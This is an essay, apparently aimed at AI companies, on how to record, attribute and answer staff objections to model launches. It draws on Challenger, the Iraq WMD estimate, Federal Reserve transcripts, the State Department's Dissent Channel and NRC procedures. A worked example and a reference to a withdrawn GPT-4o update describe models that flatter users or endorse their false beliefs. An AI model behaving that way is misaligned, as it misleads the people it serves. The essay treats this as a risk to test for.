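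INR was right about the tubes. They had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, according to *Case Study*, a chapter of a presidential commission's report on the intelligence failure. After the invasion, investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. So INR's view that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire related capabilities also seems to have been too strong.

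Another of INR's doubts was much easier to miss. The estimate included reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, which INR called "highly dubious". The reports were on page 24, but INR's comment was on page 84, in an annex about the aluminum tubes. According to *Niger Conclusions*, from a Senate committee's 2004 report, the drafters had put it there by accident, partly because they were in a hurry. President Bush used the uranium claim in his State of the Union speech in January 2003, citing the British government. When reporters later asked how Bush and his national security adviser could have been unaware of the doubts, an official replied that they "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document" (White House, *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2003).

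According to Mother Jones, a summary written specifically for Bush included the dissent about the tubes, but he still cited the tubes in the same speech as evidence of a weapons programme. So putting an objection in the summary can get it to the decision-maker, but it doesn't guarantee that they will give it any weight.

The government's public version, an unclassified white paper, left out most of the dissents and caveats, according to the National Security Archive (2006). Officials also removed phrases such as "we assess", which had marked statements as judgements. They told Senate staff that they did this "purely for stylistic reasons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. An AI company should therefore put an objection right next to the claim it disputes, and copy the two together into every later version.

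### The fields of a dissent record

The shuttle certificate, NASA's procedure and the Iraq estimate each include things the others lack. Together with the failures in earlier cases, they suggest nine fields for a usable dissent record. This list comes from a handful of cases, and no experiment supports it.

The **claim** should be one sentence, narrow enough to turn out false. Otherwise people will answer an objection nobody made. For example, a reader who knew only that the Energy Department "dissented" might have thought it doubted the whole nuclear programme.

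The **evidence** field should separate what both sides accept from what they dispute. It also lets someone share a fact that only they know, such as a strange transcript. An impression should count as evidence if the writer labels it as an impression.

The objector should state their **confidence** as a percentage, with a time period where one matters. A percentage prevents arguments like the one over "probable". It also separates serious worries from slight ones, which the answer "Unlikely" in Anthropic's staff survey did not do.

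A **requested action** makes clear what the objector wants. Rockwell's ambiguous warning about ice before the Challenger launch apparently lacked one. If the objector wants three more days of testing, the record should include the number of days.

Objectors and the person defending the launch should also write down **what would change their minds**, so that a disagreement doesn't turn into a standoff. In 2002, many analysts treated Iraq's explanation that its aluminum tubes were for rockets as a cover story. The presidential commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

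A **prediction** is something people can check after the launch, like the Marshall engineers' four foam losses. Without one, an objector can later claim to have foreseen almost any problem, and the company can deny that anyone did. How to score these predictions is a matter for the postmortem.

The **reply** should address the claim. OpenAI's reported answer to the monitoring emails did not, and a blank reply field would have made that harder to overlook. Griffin gave real reasons at a press briefing, but they aren't on the certificate. A company also needs a deadline for replies, or the field will stay empty.

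Someone must also **accept the residual risk**, and the record should identify that person at least by role. Otherwise a manager may decide on a risk that should go to a higher level, as happened with Challenger's seals. On STS-121, the shuttle programme manager, Wayne Hale, rated the ramps as too great a risk to accept alone and passed the decision to his superiors.

A **review date** keeps people from renewing a temporary exception over and over, as NASA did with its waiver for Challenger's seals. Griffin accepted the old ramps for only "a few" flights, and writing a date or a number of flights on the certificate would have held NASA to that limit.

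### A worked example

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model update on Tuesday. The employee who wrote the launch memo thinks there is a 2% chance that the update will reinforce users' false beliefs, because it did as well as the current model on the company's standard tests. A tester who has spent a week talking to the update thinks the chance is 30%.

The tester could write, "I'm a bit worried about this one. It seems too agreeable, and I think we should be careful." The decision-maker could agree with every word and still launch on Tuesday. No reader could tell from this message that the tester thinks the risk is 15 times higher than the memo's estimate.

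A full record would look more like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In long conversations with users who hold a false belief, the update endorses the belief at least twice as often as the current model does. |
| Evidence | Agreed: the standard tests contain no conversation longer than five messages. In 20 long conversations with each model, the update endorsed the false belief 6 times and the current model once. Disputed: whether these conversations resemble real ones. |
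| Confidence | Tester 30%, because the sample is small and the tester chose the topics. Launch memo 2%. |
| Requested action | Delay the release by three days. Run 400 scripted long conversations with each model, and have people grade them without knowing which model they are reading. |
| What would change the tester's mind | The tester will withdraw the objection if the update's rate is no more than two percentage points above the current model's. |
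| Prediction | If the company releases the update unchanged, graders will find that it endorses the false belief in at least 10% of relevant long conversations from the first two weeks. Tester's probability: 30%. |
| Reply | Accepted, because the standard tests are too short to settle the question. The update goes out on Friday if it passes and back to training if it fails. |
| Residual risk | The head of product accepts the risk of harms that build up over weeks, which this test cannot detect. |
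| Review date | Two weeks after release. |

The tester is right to be cautious. If the two models were equally likely to endorse false beliefs, a gap as large as six to one would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The gap is a good reason to run a bigger test, but it is too weak to justify cancelling the update.

When both percentages are written down, the decision-maker can also see whether the disagreement matters. Suppose a faulty release would do 20 times as much damage as a three-day delay, and the test would almost always catch the fault. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5%. The memo's estimate of 2% is below that threshold and the tester's 30% is above it, so the decision depends on which estimate is right. If a faulty release would do 100 times as much damage, the threshold would be 1%, and both estimates would justify the test.

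The field on what would change the tester's mind is especially useful here. Suppose the current model endorses false beliefs in 5% of long conversations, a faulty update would do so in 10%, and a sound one would match the current model. With 400 conversations per model, a faulty update would pass the tester's test only about 5% of the time, while a sound one would pass about 90% of the time. Each person's estimate should then change as follows:

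| | Before the test | If the update passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 30% | 2% | 80% |
| Author of the launch memo | 2% | 0.1% | 16% |

If the update passes, the tester's estimate will match the memo's original figure. If it fails, even the memo's author should think another delay is worthwhile. They don't need to settle whose initial estimate was better, because they can agree on what to do after either result.

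The decision-maker could have refused the request and still addressed the claim by replying, "Declined. We will release to 1% of users on Tuesday, grade 400 of their long conversations by Friday, and withdraw the update if it fails the tester's test." This plan would expose some users to the fault, but the reply is more useful than "Declined, we are committed to Tuesday," which doesn't address the claim.

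### Do forms slow launches or make concerns look weaker?

The tester's record might take an hour to write. The three-day delay came from the test, which the decision-maker was free to refuse. A tester who doesn't have time to fill in all nine fields can start with the claim, the confidence and the requested action, and add the rest later.

A bigger problem is how much decision-makers would have to read if every launch came with 50 records. The White House official who talked about footnotes argued similarly that a president can't announce a $20 billion tax cut and also disclose that one adviser wanted $18 billion. This is a fair argument against recording preferences, and NASA's guide excludes them for that reason. But it is a poor argument for leaving out INR's doubts, which were about whether a claim was true. A company could keep every record on file but require the decision-maker to read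 in full only those in which someone asks for a change to the launch.

A more serious worry is that forms make concerns look weaker. "Please don't ship this" from a respected colleague can sound far more urgent than "30%" in a table, which some readers will take to mean that the update is probably fine. INR worded its dissent carefully, while the majority called its own evidence "compelling". The White House official also played down INR's dissent by pointing out that the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

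The objector's estimate is more useful next to the level at which the decision would change. In the example, 30% looks quite different beside a threshold of 5%. The objector should also be able to speak to the decision-maker directly, since it is hard to convey alarm or answer questions on a form.

Forms can also discourage people from objecting. Many employees believe that they shouldn't speak up without solid data, and an empty box marked "evidence" may reinforce that belief. The instructions should therefore include an example of a modest objection, such as "two of us found the tone odd, and we have not tested it yet".

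Writing some concerns down will show that they are weak, and a tester who has to write "3%" may decide not to ask for a delay. That is often the right decision, but it depends on how severe the harm would be. A 1% chance of a catastrophe can justify a much longer delay than a 30% chance of an embarrassing fault, so a review chair should not rank objections by confidence alone.

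## Who is named, and who may read the record

None of the nine fields in the sample dissent record holds the objector's name. A company could name the objector, name only a role such as "the evaluations team", let one trusted recipient know who wrote the objection, or accept it anonymously. It also has to decide whether to name the person who overrides the objection, which is a much easier decision.

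### Four ways to attribute an objection

| Attribution | Credibility | Follow-up questions | Retaliation | Careless accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Readers can consider the writer's expertise and past accuracy | Easy | Most exposed | The writer's own reputation is at stake |
| Named role | Rests on the role's authority | Go to whoever holds the role, who may not know the details | Spread across a team, unless one person holds the role | Colleagues can screen out weak claims |
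| Name known to a trusted recipient | The recipient can vouch for the writer | Pass through the recipient | Depends on the recipient's discretion | The recipient can hold the writer to account |
| Anonymous | Rests on the evidence alone | Possible only if the writer checks for messages | Lowest, if many people could have written it | Little to discourage it |

Knowing who raised an objection can help readers judge it. If four of a tester's last five objections turned out to be right, the decision-maker should take the sixth seriously. But readers may also dismiss a sound argument because its author is junior or has objected before. A review chair can reduce this problem by circulating the claim and evidence first and the name afterwards.

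Naming a role instead of a person works best when objecting is part of the job, because colleagues then expect it and are less likely to take it personally. But recording that "the evaluations team objects" can hide a minority view within the team, as can recording that it doesn't object.

A trusted recipient is probably the best choice for an employee who fears the consequences of objecting. The recipient can confirm that the employee saw the test and pass on the decision-maker's questions without revealing the employee's name to their boss. The recipient should not report to anyone who wants the launch to go ahead. Staff also need to know in advance who else could learn the name, because a court might order the company to reveal it.

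### When only three people saw the result

Full anonymity offers much less protection in a specialist team than in a large company. Suppose only three testers saw a strange transcript, and one of them objects anonymously. A manager who guesses at random has a one in three chance of naming the right person. If one tester was on leave that week, the chance rises to one in two. If the manager also thinks one of the remaining two is four times as likely as the other to complain, the manager can be 80% confident that this tester made the objection.

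The manager could be wrong about who objected and retaliate against a tester who said nothing. A resentful manager might also keep all three testers off the next launch.

Removing identifying details would help protect anonymity, but those details are often the evidence. A warning reduced to "someone noticed odd behaviour in a test" is safe to send but gives the reader almost nothing to use.

It is better to increase the number of people who could have written the objection. The company could routinely share raw test results with 30 people, or require a written judgement from every reviewer so that submitting one attracts no attention. A colleague who trusts the tester could also rerun the test and report the result under their own name.

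### What company hotlines show

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) contains the largest recent dataset on named and anonymous reports, covering 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems and collected the data from its own customers, so the figures may not represent companies in general.

At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. The median organisation confirmed, at least in part, 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones, and this gap has barely changed since 2023. Another vendor, Safecall (2026), found that 56% of cases were anonymous. Keating, of the law firm Littler, expects anonymous reporting to increase because of job insecurity and fear of retaliation.

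The gap in confirmation rates could exist even if anonymous reporters were as honest as named ones. Investigators often can't ask anonymous reporters anything, since only 31% returned to the system after filing, and that was a five-year high. Some of the gap could also come from what people report anonymously. In the NAVEX data, 40% of discrimination reports were anonymous, compared with 8% of data privacy reports. Investigators confirmed 32% of all discrimination reports and 74% of all privacy reports.

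However, NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which could make anonymous reports look better than they are. Suppose a company receives 100 named and 100 anonymous reports, and closes 5 of the named and 25 of the anonymous ones for this reason. If it then confirms 50% of the remaining named reports and 34% of the remaining anonymous ones, it has confirmed about 48 of the original 100 named reports and 26 of the original 100 anonymous ones.

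Even so, a one in three chance of finding a real problem is high enough to justify an investigation. At the NAVEX rates, another company that received 20 named and 24 anonymous reports would find about 10 real problems from the named reports and 8 from the anonymous ones. If it refused anonymous reports, it would miss up to 8 of those 18 problems, depending on how many of the anonymous reporters would have agreed to give their names.

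Most hotline reports allege misconduct, but an objection to a launch is often about a test that someone can run again. If the objection includes enough detail to repeat the test, the writer's identity should matter less to a launch review than to a harassment investigation.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best natural experiment on attributed records comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. The committee has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 most members discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts, and it later decided to publish new ones too, after a five-year delay.

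Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, had warned that publishing transcripts could make the meetings "nearly unproductive", as quoted in LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017). The change surprised the members, so researchers can compare what the same people said when they thought their discussions were private and when they knew the public would read them.

The committee had always published its votes, but the votes hid a lot of disagreement. Meade (2005) found that members officially dissented 7.5% of the time under Greenspan, but disagreed about the interest rate roughly 30% of the time in discussion. Meade also cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 9% in official decisions and 40% in private conferences. A launch review that records only the final vote could also lose most of its minority views.

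*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examines whether members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate at Fed meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members were less likely to do so after 1993, even after the study accounted for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

The researchers used votes as a check, since votes were already public and publishing transcripts should not have affected them. *The cost of central bank transparency*, their summary of the work, reports no effect on votes in their statistical model. But in the raw counts, dissenting votes fell from 35 in 1989–1992 to 13 in 1994–1997, while spoken disagreements by voting members fell from 48 to 27. Something besides the transcripts, such as Greenspan's growing authority, may have been discouraging dissent.

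Publicity might also make people prepare better. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) looked for both effects by using software to analyse what the 19 members serving in late 1993 said over the same nine years. It separated the part of each meeting where members gave their views of the economy, which they had usually prepared, from the later part where Greenspan proposed a policy and the others gave less scripted responses.

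| Average change per member after 1993 | Views of the economy | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +10% | +30% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −29% |

The meetings became more quantitative and more scripted. But the economy was also changing, and Fed staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and his co-authors therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build.

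In the first part, newcomers increased their use of numbers more than veterans did, and raised a wider range of topics relative to veterans. In the policy discussion, they cut back more on questions and statements, kept to fewer topics and used language less associated with dissent. This is good evidence that publicity encouraged preparation and conformity. The evidence on open dissent is weaker, because the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant when the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's own measure.

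Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit from preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. After 1993, other members, particularly Greenspan, became more likely to take up topics that newcomers raised, though discussing a topic more widely doesn't necessarily improve the decision.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure decision quality directly, using 5,570 policy recommendations from 1970 to 2008. After the change, disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points for the average governor and by less than half as much for the average regional bank president. Yet they estimated that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates. Publication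 helped in recessions but did harm in booms. Nobody can observe the correct interest rate, so these results depend heavily on the researchers' model.

The most useful finding for AI companies is that publicity did more good in the prepared part of the meeting and more harm in the spontaneous part. A review chair could therefore put names on the written submissions, leave the discussion untranscribed, and then record each person's final position.

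The conformity effect could be stronger at an AI company, because a tester's manager could read the record the following week. Fed governors have terms of up to 14 years, and their words became public five years later.

### Naming the person who overrides

A company should always record who overrode an objection, even when it keeps the objector's name confidential. A tester who objects takes a personal risk, usually without any authority over the result. The decision-maker has that authority as part of the job and is much harder to punish. An entry could read, "Objection from a tester known to the safety committee, overridden by [name], head of product".

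If the record doesn't name the person who overrode an objection, everyone involved can assume that somebody else accepted the risk. Three months after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, outsiders still didn't know who had authorised it. Names also let others check a manager's judgement over time. It is useful to know whether 19 of a manager's 20 overrides turned out well or badly. The Fed studies suggest that people prepare more carefully when they expect others to examine their judgement, though none of the studies tested naming the people who override objections.

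Managers might respond by becoming too cautious. Someone who will take the blame for a bad launch, but not for a needless delay, has a reason to delay even when the risk is tiny. The company can weaken this incentive by also naming whoever accepts an objection, and by recording the expected losses from waiting. People who later judge the decision can then see what it was meant to achieve.

If a council decides whether to launch, the record should give each member's position on the launch. Otherwise a chair could report a decision that no individual has to defend. The company doesn't have to publish all these names, because a controversial launch can attract threats. It may be enough to publish a person's role, as long as the board and any investigators can find out who held it.

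### Who inside the company may read an objection

The decision-maker, the launch reviewers and whoever must reply to the objection need its full claim and evidence. The board's safety committee should see at least every overridden objection. Fewer people need the objector's name. Dangerous details, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, belong in a restricted attachment.

Circulating the record more widely can help, because an engineer on another project may recognise the fault or know that the test was broken. But it also makes a leak more likely. If each reader has a 1% chance of passing the record on, the chance that somebody does is about 5% with five readers and 39% with fifty. The company could share the claim and evidence with all fifty and the objector's name with only five.

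### Lawsuits and the temptation not to write

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A record showing that an executive read a warning and launched anyway could be the most valuable document a plaintiff obtains.

Litigation has already exposed internal warnings at OpenAI. In October 2025, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company about a 52-page memo criticising Sam Altman. He had sent it to the independent directors two years earlier, using disappearing emails because he feared leaks. The memo was about Altman's honesty and management, not a model launch, but objectors should still assume that a confidential warning may eventually become public.

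Companies can respond to this risk by writing less down. The Fed's committee had a mild version of the problem. Hansen and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a former governor, who recalled that Greenspan visited the other governors before meetings to tell them which way he was leaning. Meyer joined only after the 1993 change, so his account can't show that the transcripts caused these private talks.

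From 2008, Google deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless they turned the history on, and it continued after receiving notice to preserve evidence for an antitrust case, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Courthouse News reported that in a separate case over its app store, Google left each employee to decide whether to save chats. The judge in that case, James Donato, ordered Google to hand over about 52,000 more chats.

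Google also trained staff to use attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice from discovery. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* quotes instructions to put a lawyer in the "to" field, mark the email as privileged and "ask the lawyer a question". The Justice Department (2022) alleged that Google was teaching staff to hide ordinary business messages. In one example from the American Bar Association's *No, Adding an Attorney on an Email Does Not Automatically Make It*, a product manager asked whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread".

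That was one side's allegation, but judges later reached similar views. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes Judge Donato calling Google's use of the privilege label a "frankly astonishing abuse". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also admitted marking emails as privileged just to show they were confidential.

The penalties varied:

- **App store.** Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve evidence. He considered it fair to tell jurors that they could hold the missing chats against the company.
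- **Search.** In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail, but declined to impose sanctions, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*.
- **Advertising technology.** In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found a "systemic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence. She decided that sanctions were unnecessary because the government had won on the available evidence, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reported.

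A cynical lawyer could conclude that deleting chats works. Judge Mehta was not surprised that the search case lacked more openly damaging evidence, according to Above the Law's *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject To Lit Hold* (2024). Google still lost both government cases, but a company facing a weaker case might have won.

These were antitrust cases, but the incentive is the same for safety warnings. Suppose that keeping dissent records adds $20 million to a company's legal costs after one launch in 100, and prevents a $100 million incident in one launch in 200. On average, the records cost $200,000 per launch and save $500,000. But the company may still stop keeping them, because its legal department sees the cost in every lawsuit and nobody sees the incidents that the records prevented.

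A record can also help the company defend itself. A recorded reply such as "we ran the test you asked for, and the update passed" is evidence that the company took care. Without it, the company may have to rely on an executive's memory against a former employee's.

Sending every safety objection through a lawyer is a poor compromise. Copying in a lawyer doesn't make an ordinary message privileged, and even when a message is privileged, the facts in it are not. The company would also have to restrict who reads the objection to keep the privilege, so fewer engineers could correct it or act on it. Staff who have a legal question should send it in a separate message and leave the test results in the dissent record.

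Some of Google's advice to its staff was sensible. The training told them to "Avoid Communicating When Angry or Tired", according to Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*. An AI company can teach testers to write "the update endorsed a false belief in 6 of 20 conversations" instead of "this thing is going to kill someone". It should set a retention period for dissent records before any dispute begins, and suspend deletion as soon as it expects a lawsuit.

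## Requiring an answer: reply, appeal and the power to delay

A manager can file a dissent record unread and later cite it as proof that the company "considered" the concern. Staff at the US State Department foresaw this problem. According to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, after the department issued its first instructions for submitting dissenting opinions in November 1971, the chair of the Open Forum, a staff discussion group, objected that nobody was required to act on the opinions. The group wanted a named office to pass each dissent to senior officials and respond to its recommendations. In April 1972 the department officially created the Dissent Channel and put the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff in charge of it.

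### The Dissent Channel

The State Department's dissent channel grew out of a protest in April 1970, when about 250 employees signed a statement against the bombing of Cambodia. *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, from the American Foreign Service Association, recounts that President Nixon wanted to fire them but the department resisted. By February 1971, officers could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), but no office had a duty to answer until 14 months later.

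The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* explains that the channel covers substantive disagreements about policy and promises "serious, high-level review, and response". It is open to employees who are US citizens, but the State Department's 1998 rules excluded contractors and retirees. The Policy Planning Staff is supposed to acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a full reply within 30 to 60 working days.

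Staff send only a few messages a year and most stay confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often a reply comes with a change of policy. The famous cases are not encouraging. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy didn't change. In January 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary publicly replied that they should "get with the program" or leave.

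Both of those messages leaked. A leak can put pressure on officials, but it also lets them treat the dissent as a political attack. If the dissent stays confidential, an official can send an empty reply that nobody outside will read.

A reply can also come too late to be useful. On July 13, 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn about the Taliban's advance. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later testified that he had read and answered the message, and that the department was already doing some of what it asked. Kabul fell on August 15. Even at the fast end of the channel's normal schedule, thirty working days, a reply would not have been due until August 24.

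The State Department's manual still mentions the dissent channel, exempting its messages from the review required before staff speak publicly. This is only weak evidence of how well the channel works now.

### Two procedures at the US nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, has a more detailed system. It uses one procedure for draft documents and another for positions it has already adopted.

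Non-concurrence, the procedure for drafts, is the closer match for a launch review. According to the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, an employee who helped write or review a draft can formally disagree with it by writing down the objection and its possible effect on the agency's mission. The employee's supervisor and a coordinator then contribute to an evaluation, and an approver responds.

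The person signing the document can go ahead before the evaluation is finished if there is a "compelling reason". *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended requiring the signer to coordinate first with the director of the office that runs the process. This safeguard is sensible because almost any deadline can seem compelling to the manager who set it.

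Once the NRC has issued the document, the employee can raise the same concern again as a Differing Professional Opinion, or DPO. The NRC (2023) set out these steps in a directive:

1. An employee or contractor normally tries to settle the matter informally, then files a form. It describes the agency's position, the disagreement, what could happen if nothing changes, and some alternatives.
2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and may try to broker an agreement.
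3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people. One comes from a list of names that the submitter can provide. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and as far as possible nobody on the panel should have worked on the disputed position.
4. The panel seeks the submitter's agreement on a summary of the issues, investigates, and reports within 75 business days. It should not consider the submitter's qualifications or possible motives.
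5. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision within 30 business days and explains it in writing. The panel's advice isn't binding.
6. An employee, but not a contractor, then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them.

The goals were 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal. A submitter who took the full 15 days to appeal could wait 227 business days, or more than ten months.

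The submitter can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their name, but managers decide whether to publish it. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website. It must also set completion dates for any follow-up work and tell the submitter about delays. Requiring these steps is better than requiring only a reply, because an organisation can agree with an objector in writing and then do nothing.

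The NRC's process has two clear weaknesses. At step 5, an office head rules on a complaint about that office's own work, which makes the appeal important. If the submitter withdraws the objection, the NRC keeps the file but doesn't list it on the website, so a manager who talks someone into withdrawing can leave colleagues with much less to see.

The agency also doesn't automatically suspend a decision while the panel works. In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued in a DPO that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. The NRC let the plant keep running and rejected his final appeal 14 months later, in September 2014. Peck got a reasoned answer, but the agency would have taken just as long to confirm a valid warning.

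### Whether NRC staff trust the system

The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study of reprisals. In a 2015 survey, 77% of staff thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, compared with 45% in 1998. Fewer staff, about 62%, were willing to object formally through non-concurrence or a DPO. About 15% were unwilling, and 82% of those feared negative consequences. Around a third thought that using the procedures harmed careers, while half didn't know.

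People who had filed non-concurrences were much more negative. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents reported poor performance reviews after filing, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). An NRC spokesman pointed out that a division chief had recently filed an objection and still had his job, but a senior manager has less to fear than a junior engineer.

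The survey pool was small, and the NRC warned against generalising from it. The agency's inspector general had checked some of these complaints in 2010 and confirmed that several people's ratings fell straight after they objected, but could not show that objecting was the cause. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define what they expected from the process and tell staff.

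It is harder to find out whether the objections improved any decisions. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. Objectors mostly doubted that the procedures led to good decisions, while the managers who had to decide mostly complained about the time and effort. The NRC's tracking data supported the complaints about slowness but could not be used to test the other concerns. An AI company should record whether each objection changed anything, as well as how long the reply took.

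Harrison also found broad agreement that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. Fairness is a decent reason to keep them, but they would have failed as safety procedures if they never changed a decision.

### The 2026 overhaul

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set new target deadlines of 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence, down from a historical 59, and 11 to 21 for a differing professional opinion (DPO), down from 135. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that many of the issues "are not all that safety significant".

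The NRC now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, checks whether it has dealt with the issue before, and frees the assigned reviewers from other work. Two pilot non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days. King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough, but two cases can't show that, and neither was a DPO.

A fast answer helps objectors if it arrives in time to matter. Ranking issues by importance is riskier, because people who disagree about a hazard often disagree about how important it is. NASA's managers, for example, did not think the shuttle's seals were an urgent problem. Checking for repeats could cause a similar problem, since the fifth report of a small fault can matter more than the first. The 2023 rules let staff reopen an issue if they had significant new information, and a company copying the system should count another occurrence as new information.

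The reform also came from outside the agency. Congress told the NRC to make sure that any delay caused by a differing opinion was proportionate to the opinion's safety significance, and a presidential order demanded wider changes. According to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, now sit on a board overseeing that order. Staff may be less willing to object if they think the agency's leaders are under pressure to approve reactors quickly.

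Objections do still reach the final decision-makers. In a paper on changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that staff had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen out minor problems. The commissioners approved the staff's inspection proposals in March 2026 and gave directions for revising the screening criteria, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It isn't clear whether the objection influenced the commissioners, but they could consider it before deciding.

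### What counts as an answer

Standards bodies have considered when a reply to an objection is good enough. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, avoids formal votes and looks for "rough consensus". In RFC 7282, a 2014 guidance document, the engineer Pete Resnick explained that a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. To address an objection, the group has to understand it and have a good reason for thinking it isn't a fatal flaw.

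Having more people on one side is not a good reason to decide in its favor. Five people who have found a real technical flaw can therefore hold up a hundred who haven't answered them, but no one can hold up the group by repeating a complaint it has already answered, even if a hundred people join in. If Anthropic had applied this test to its survey of 16 staff, the important question would have been whether anyone had answered the five people's reasons, rather than how many of them still said yes.

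A participant who thinks the chair of an IETF group has made a wrong judgment can appeal through three higher levels. The IETF deliberately sets no fixed deadline for deciding these appeals.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, has a procedure called a Formal Objection. The objector must give reasons and is encouraged to propose changes to resolve the problem. Since 2023, a council made up mostly of elected members has ruled on objections that the staff can't settle. The staff have up to 90 days to begin forming the council. The council publishes its reasons, and members who disagree can add a minority opinion.

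Resolving formal objections can be very slow. Google, Apple and Mozilla objected to a standard for digital identifiers in 2021, and the World Wide Web Consortium's director took about ten months to overrule them. A standards body can accept such delays because a bad standard may last for decades. An AI company usually can't, but it could copy the IETF's test for an adequate reply, which takes no extra time.

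### How much power an objection should carry

If objections are **advice only**, one person can decide quickly and is clearly responsible for the result. This works well when the decision-maker is curious and has time to read, but fails when they are busy or have already made up their mind. The objector may never learn which of these was the reason.

A **mandatory written reply** at least makes the decision-maker give a reason that other people can check. According to Harrison, the Food and Drug Administration requires a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation to write a memo explaining why. The danger is that replies become boilerplate, such as "we carefully considered your concern". A company can reduce this risk by asking somebody outside the launch team to check only whether the reply addresses the claim. The objector shouldn't make that judgement alone, since some people will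 never accept that they have had an answer.

**Automatic escalation**, which NASA uses for formal dissents, sends an unresolved objection to a more senior person without requiring anyone's permission. It prevents a middle manager from quietly closing an issue, but senior people usually know less about the technical details and can review only so many disputes. It also gives managers a reason to press the objector to withdraw before the objection escalates, so the company should escalate withdrawn objections too, with a brief explanation of why the person withdrew.

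A short automatic delay gives the objector time to collect evidence. It also shifts the burden of acting away from the objector, who would otherwise have to persuade someone to stop the launch.

The main argument against letting staff delay a launch is that they could use the power strategically. A rival team could file an objection to push back a competing product, and 20 employees could file one after another to turn a three-day delay into 60 days. To limit this, the company could allow only one delay per launch, hear every objection during those three days, and require two people to request it. Suppose a faulty release does 20 times as much damage as a three-day delay. If staff used the delay 12 times a year, preventing one faulty release every 20 months would offset the damage from the delays.

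A **veto** stops the launch until its holder gives way. It is the strongest protection against a decision-maker who is determined to go ahead, but it can be expensive. Suppose one launch in ten is faulty. Each of five reviewers independently spots a faulty launch half the time, and wrongly objects to a sound one 5% of the time. The results would depend on how many reviewers it takes to block a launch:

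| | Faulty launches stopped | Sound launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can block | 97% | 23% |
| A majority must agree to block | 50% | 0.1% |

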